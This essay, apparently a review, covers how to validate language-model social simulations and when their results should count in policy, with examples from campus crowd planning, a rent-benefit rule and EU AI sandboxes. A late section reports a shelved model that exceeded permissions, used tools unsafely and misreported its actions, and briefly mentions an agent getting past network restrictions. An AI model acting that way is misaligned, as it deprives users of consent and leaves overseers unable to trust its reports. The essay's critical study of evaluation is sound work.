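Differences between people are one such detail. Schelling's model produces segregation even when every household has the same preferences, but in the earlier protest example, a single person's threshold decides whether one person protests or a hundred do. Language models tend to give typical answers. Wu and colleagues describe a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. That might be good enough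 for studying the most common guess, but not for studying a process that one unusual player can set off.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 social simulations that used language models. Most compared their results with data on people, but fewer than half checked whether the simulated actors varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found less variety. When simulated actors vary less than people, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to broad patterns in a group's behaviour.

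### Checking against past events

Researchers can test a simulation by giving it the conditions before a past event and comparing its prediction with what happened, as a platform could do with PolicySim. The comparison means little unless the simulation predicts the outcome better than a simple assumption, such as that nothing will change.

This test is harder to carry out with language models, because their training data may include accounts of the event. Wu and colleagues note that removing names and dates may not solve the problem, since a model can sometimes identify the event from the remaining details. A referendum in which an island country votes to leave a large trading bloc, for example, would be easy to recognise. Researchers can instead use events that happened after the model was trained, or unpublished results.

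Knowing the outcome can also mislead the researchers. Suppose they try 20 versions of a simulation, and each has a 5% chance of matching a past event by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one version matches is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If researchers try 20 versions of a simulation and publish only the one that worked, readers will see an impressive match with real events and won't know about the other 19. Researchers can instead report every version they tried and test the chosen one on events they didn't use to select it. They can also require it to match several patterns at once, such as prices, sales and the number of firms, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

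### Registering forecasts in advance

A better safeguard is to register a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers would record which version of the simulation they used, what they expect to happen, and how and by when they will measure it. They also need to say what result would count as a failure. The Nasdaq model's prediction of an unclear effect on investors' wealth would not have met this requirement.

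Suppose a platform plans to change its feed, and researchers register a forecast that the spread of false stories will fall by 5% to 10%. A fall of 7% would support the simulation, and a fall of 1% would count against it. One success could still be luck, since a simulation that guessed at random whether a measure would rise or fall would have a 50% chance of being right once, but only about a 3% chance of being right five times in a row.

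Philosophers disagree about why a successful prediction should count for more than an equally good fit to known facts. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, reports that even the mild view that both count but prediction counts more has been hard to justify. Historians can't easily settle the question either, and have argued, for instance, over whether nineteenth-century scientists gave the wave theory of light special credit for predicting a bright spot in the middle of a shadow. For simulations, predictions have a practical advantage because researchers can't adjust the settings to match a result they haven't seen.

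Publishing a forecast might change the outcome, as with the drivers who stay away from a bridge. Researchers can avoid this by giving a sealed copy to an independent body and publishing the forecast once the outcome is known. A more serious limit is that forecasts test a simulation only on the kinds of change that actually occur. A simulation that correctly predicts the effects of ten small adjustments to a feed may fail when the platform stops recommending posts, because users may respond in ways that none of the adjustments provoked.

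### What a good test environment needs

Some requirements for a sound simulation apply before any comparison with reality. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a set of six for societies of language models, known as PIMMUR:

- Profile: the agents differ from one another.
- Interaction: they interact naturally and do not follow a script.
- Memory: they remember earlier exchanges.
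- Minimal control: their instructions do not determine the outcome.
- Unawareness: they cannot work out the hypothesis that the researchers are testing.
- Realism: the researchers compare the results with real data, not just with a simplified theory.

The instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" in *Emergence World* is hard to reconcile with the minimal control requirement, at least in a study of how much conflict arises. The unawareness requirement covers what the researchers hope to find as well as the fact that there is a test. An agent that can't guess what they hope to find might behave naturally even if it knows it is in an experiment. Only the last requirement involves evidence about the real world, so a simulation could meet the other five and still be wrong.

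The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for proposals sets five requirements for environments in which many AI agents interact. Such an environment should have a realistic number and variety of agents and capture the behaviour of the most capable models. Researchers should be able to study dangerous behaviour in it without releasing anything harmful, and to reproduce results so they can compare methods. The fifth requirement is external validity, meaning that researchers can say when to trust the results.

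These are goals for future work, and some of them conflict. For example, live internet access makes an environment more realistic but less safe. Reproducible results can be consistently wrong, so reproducibility does not establish external validity. To help with external validity, the foundation invites methods that use data from real deployments to design environments and check their results.

Using small models as proxies for the most capable ones allows more runs, but the proxies may behave differently. Suppose a run costs $1 with the most capable model and 2 cents with a proxy, so that $1,000 pays for 1,000 runs with the first or 50,000 with the second. If the capable model fails about 5% of the time, chance typically shifts the estimated failure rate by 0.7 percentage points in 1,000 runs, but by only 0.1 points in 50,000. The proxy therefore gives a more accurate estimate only if its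 failure rate is within about 0.7 points of the capable model's. To check this, researchers would have to run both models on the same tasks, and repeat the comparison whenever the capable model changed.

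## When should a simulated result count in policy and regulation?

Officials have seldom used language-model simulations in real planning. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a rare case. The researchers spent 16 months building a simulation with five officials at Carnegie Mellon University who handle emergency planning and crisis communication. The officials had not promised to use it. They usually took the previous year's plan and discussed how to improve it.

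### What the officials wanted

In the first version, 100 AI agents played students who read an official lockdown announcement and messaged one another about it. The officials worried a great deal about misinformation, but they doubted this version would be useful. Much of what students say in an emergency goes through private channels, so the officials had nothing to check the simulation against. The project therefore switched to simulating the crowd leaving the graduation ceremony, which the officials could watch every year.

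When the officials saw 500 agents leave a simplified stadium, they noticed omissions, including the aisles, people with disabilities and the volunteers who direct the crowd. The third version of the simulation added these and had 3,000 agents, and the officials used recordings of it to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony. The researchers attended the ceremony and found that this simulation had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of the crowd. Students looking for their relatives caused the worst congestion.

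The final version had about 13,000 agents. A language model set each agent's destination and wrote its messages to others, and ordinary program code moved the agents through the stadium. Before using the simulation to explore emergencies, three of the officials first agreed that a simulated routine departure looked like the ones they knew. In the simulation, opening an unused exit cut the time for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review. The officials adopted two other proposals that they could carry out themselves: new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies.

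Li and colleagues report that officials found the simulation useful only where they could check it, and that the trust they developed there extended to emergencies. They also report that the simulation's mistakes brought out knowledge that interviews had missed, that the stadium and its procedures mattered as much as the agents, and that officials' requests changed as the simulation improved.

The finding about trust does not show that the trust was deserved. People leaving a ceremony are not afraid, as they might be in a bomb threat, when the police would also take command. The researchers also added families to the simulation after watching the 2025 ceremony, then compared the new version with that same ceremony. The next ceremony would be a fairer test. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the changes make anyone safer, and that one university may not be typical.

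*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) recommends that officials use simulations to discover questions, not to predict what will happen. The officials did this when they noticed who was missing. But the 23% is a prediction, so the university would need stronger evidence before paying for a new exit on that basis. The same applies to the team's later tool, *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026). It lets officials change a scenario while it runs and compare the outcomes, which makes it easier to ask questions but does not make the answers more accurate.

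### Three preconditions

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (April 2026), Luo, Arora and Guirado argue that neither good intentions nor good engineering is enough to justify using a simulation. Well-meaning officials can be misled if the simulation is inaccurate, and people who mean harm can exploit an accurate one. An attacker, for example, could use a simulated crowd to find where to cause the most disruption. They propose three preconditions for using such simulations in consequential decisions.

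Suppose a city pays a rent benefit of €3,000 a year to 10,400 households, 400 of which no longer qualify. The city is considering a rule requiring every household to confirm its income online each month. A company simulates the recipients with language models and predicts that the rule would end payments to all 400 ineligible households, and also to 200 of the 10,000 eligible ones, who would miss a deadline.

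First, nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. Suppose a company fits its agents to a city's records. If disabled recipients missed appointments because the benefits office had no lift, the agents may behave as though disabled people were unreliable. The error then appears in the council's papers as a figure, which later models may use as a starting point.

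Luo and colleagues would give such a simulation a significant role only if its developers had checked it against the group's own reports, calibrated it with data gathered jointly with the group, and disclosed what it cannot capture. Otherwise, the city should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.

The people missing from a simulation can change its answer. Suppose 1,000 of the qualifying households have no reliable internet connection, and 30% of them would miss a deadline, compared with 2% of the others. The rule would then cut off

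0.30 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000 = 480

qualifying households instead of 200. Admitting that the simulation excludes households without internet makes the report more honest, but the rule would still apply to them. The city would have to exempt them or test the rule on them in another way.

Luo and colleagues also argue that nobody can independently check a simulation of a marginalised group, because past discrimination shaped the historical data. This is a good reason not to rely on old records, but the city could collect new data. For example, it could ask 500 randomly chosen households to confirm their income every month and count how many miss a deadline, without stopping anyone's payments.

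The second precondition is that the people a simulation represents should help make it. Benefit recipients would help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the measure of success before anyone built the model, because asking for comments at the end would not be enough. They would then check the model against their own experience, see the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.

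The choice of what to measure shows why early involvement matters. If the company measures only savings, the rule saves €1.8 million a year in its simulation, including €600,000 withheld from households that are entitled to it. If the rule really cuts off 480 such households, the saving rises to €2.64 million, so the rule looks better because it harms more people. Recipients would probably want to count wrongly stopped payments as well. The acceptable number of wrongly stopped payments is a political question, and Luo and colleagues fear that a simulation will make it look technical.

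The graduation project supports the practical side of this argument, because people who knew the event noticed what the developers had missed. But the researchers worked mainly with officials, not with students, relatives or disabled guests. Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any disagreement between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. Recipients who attend a workshop may not be typical, and those who struggle with online forms may also be the least likely to come.

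The third precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. The commissioning body should not control the validation, and people affected by the result should be able to challenge it.

If a household loses its benefit by mistake, the company may blame the city's data, the officials may point to the company's report, and the councillors may say they followed expert advice. A sensible division would make the council answerable for the rule it adopted and the company for the accuracy it claimed. Without a record of who made which choice, the household may have nobody to hold responsible. Luo and colleagues point out that American discrimination law also requires a decision that people can trace to someone.

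Companies that sell simulated audiences often keep the workings of their agents secret, so the city's contract would have to include a right to inspect them. Publishing everything is also risky, because a government that wanted to cut spending could use the model to find the paperwork that discourages the most claimants. An independent inspector with full access could check the model without releasing it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and update reports on who built a simulation, how they validated it, who should interpret it and how well it worked in earlier uses.

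### Would strict conditions leave only intuition?

If these conditions are too hard to meet, the city may skip the simulation and rely on its officials' judgement, which nobody validates either. One of the Carnegie Mellon officials said they usually plan by sitting with the police, looking at a map and deciding to send three officers somewhere, without asking how long that will take or what everyone else will be doing. According to Wu and colleagues, supporters of simulation also stress that research with human participants is expensive and hard to scale up.

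Suppose officials' judgement picks the better of two rules 60% of the time, an unchecked simulation 65%, and a simulation that meets all three preconditions 80%. If only one city in five can afford to meet the preconditions and the rest fall back on judgement, cities choose correctly in

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%

of cases. They would do slightly better if they all used unchecked simulations. But if an unchecked simulation is right only half the time, the strict conditions are clearly worth having.

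Officials can't judge which of these situations applies by how convincing the agents seem. *GPS-Bench* cites a review of 35 studies that used such simulated societies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. A bad failure could also discredit the method for a long time. Luo and colleagues compare this with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which American public support for nuclear power took more than forty years to recover.

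The city can reduce the work by matching the preconditions to its use of the simulation, as medical regulators do. A quick simulation is enough to find confusing questions on the form, but the city should meet all three preconditions if it cites the figure of 200 households as a reason to adopt the rule.

Officials can also run a trial with real people instead of relying on simulation or intuition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends simulations for generating hypotheses and pre-testing, but not as a substitute for field experiments. In the city's case, the trial with 500 households would provide better evidence about missed deadlines than the simulation or the officials' judgement.

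### Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under official supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The tests can involve real users. National authorities run the sandboxes, and each member state must have its own or share one with other countries. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may also set up an EU-level sandbox for certain systems.

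The European Commission's *Article 58* requires applicants to meet published criteria and the authority to give them a decision within three months. Small companies normally take part free of charge. Each participant agrees with the authority on a plan for what the company will test and how it will manage the risks.

Taking part in a sandbox does not prove that a system is safe or legal. The company receives an exit report and can ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Their explanatory text, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), states that leaving a sandbox is not approval to sell the system and creates no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements. Authorities should, however, take both documents into account favourably to speed up the later assessment.

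The legal protection is also limited. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for harm to other people, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* sets out. Suppose such a company tests a chatbot that advises claimants on the city's rent benefit, and bad advice costs one of them €3,000. The claimant could still seek compensation under ordinary liability law. The authority can also suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024).

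The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that some critics say liability for harm caused by their experiments will deter companies from joining sandboxes. Without that liability, the people harmed by a failed experiment would bear the losses themselves. Supporters of sandboxes point to a British one for financial companies, whose participants raised significantly more capital than comparable firms. This is evidence that the sandbox helped companies attract investors, but it doesn't show whether it protected their customers.

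Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up their sandboxes. In May, only one of the 27 had one operating. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The Commission's detailed rules arrived less than nine months before the new deadline.

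EU governments have since agreed a separate recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of products, summarised in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Under the recommendation, countries should have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as non-binding but sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

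### Why a supervised trial and a simulation differ

The company with the benefits chatbot could test it on simulated users, on real claimants in a sandbox, or on both. The two kinds of test help answer different questions.

| Question | Simulation | Supervised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Do claimants understand the advice? | Only if the stand-ins misunderstand things as people do | The company can observe this directly |
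| How often do rare errors occur? | Many runs can find them, if the simulation includes their causes | A small trial will probably miss them |
| What happens if thousands apply on the same day? | The company can try this safely | Hard to arrange with a few hundred people |
| Would a different benefit rule work better? | The researchers can change the rule | The trial normally takes place under the existing rule |

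Suppose the chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice to one claimant in 1,000. A trial with 200 claimants has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including no such case. A simulation with 100,000 conversations would produce about 100 cases if it reproduced whatever causes the error. But if the error occurs when people send blurred photographs of their documents, and the simulated claimants send perfect text, the simulation will produce none.

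The company should therefore simulate first, because it can correct some errors before they affect anyone. If it registers a forecast before the trial, it will test the simulation as well as the chatbot.

A sandbox participant usually tests a product against existing law. The EU governments' recommendation allows temporary exemptions from specific requirements, so some sandboxes can also test a rule change, but only on a small scale. To study what would happen if every city adopted the monthly income check, researchers would still need a simulation or evidence from places that have tried it.

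### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the tests reportedly found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. They also found that it had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A test that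 counted only completed tasks might therefore have favoured the new model, just as counting only savings favours the city's rule.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the newspaper's report did not identify the two evaluations in which the model did worse. Press accounts give no failure rates or task counts, and do not make clear how much the tests relied on simulation. AISI's published simulations tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot confirm the results for its successor. The incident of 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training, cannot confirm them either, because OpenAI says it involved a different model.

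There is still some reason to believe the company, because a developer has less incentive to invent bad results and give up a launch than to exaggerate good results and go ahead. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a cautious decision may also have helped its reputation.

OpenAI could reasonably withhold the model on weaker evidence than it would have needed to release it. It only had to show that the new version was worse than the old one in ways that mattered, and a false alarm would have delayed the release. If it had released a model that exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions, users might have discovered the damage too late.

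The decision still falls short of the accountability that Luo and colleagues want for policy simulations. OpenAI itself ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision. If it had considered the same results good enough, it could have released the model without outsiders knowing how close the decision had been.

### A policy simulation without published results

A simulation offered to policymakers at the 2026 World Summit on the Information Society Forum, a UN event, has not yet been tested even this much. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announces a 45-minute session on 7 July by Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University. Their wargame tests whether a treaty clause or policy holds up under pressure from opponents, sudden crises and splits between allies.

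The British government already tests policies against imagined futures, and researchers have tested enforcement rules on simulated markets, so the organisers' claim that no equivalent method exists for testing governance frameworks themselves is hard to accept. The organisers also say that their method is replicable and that simulation provides the evidence base for treaty negotiators. Their announcement contains no results to support either claim, though it is an invitation to a session, not a research paper.

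An independent group could test wargaming on old agreements, some with loopholes that came to light later and some that worked well. Players who did not know the history would look for weaknesses in the agreements by playing the wargame, while lawyers spent the same number of hours reading the texts. The wargame would be worth the extra effort if its players found more of the real loopholes than the lawyers did, without raising many more false alarms.
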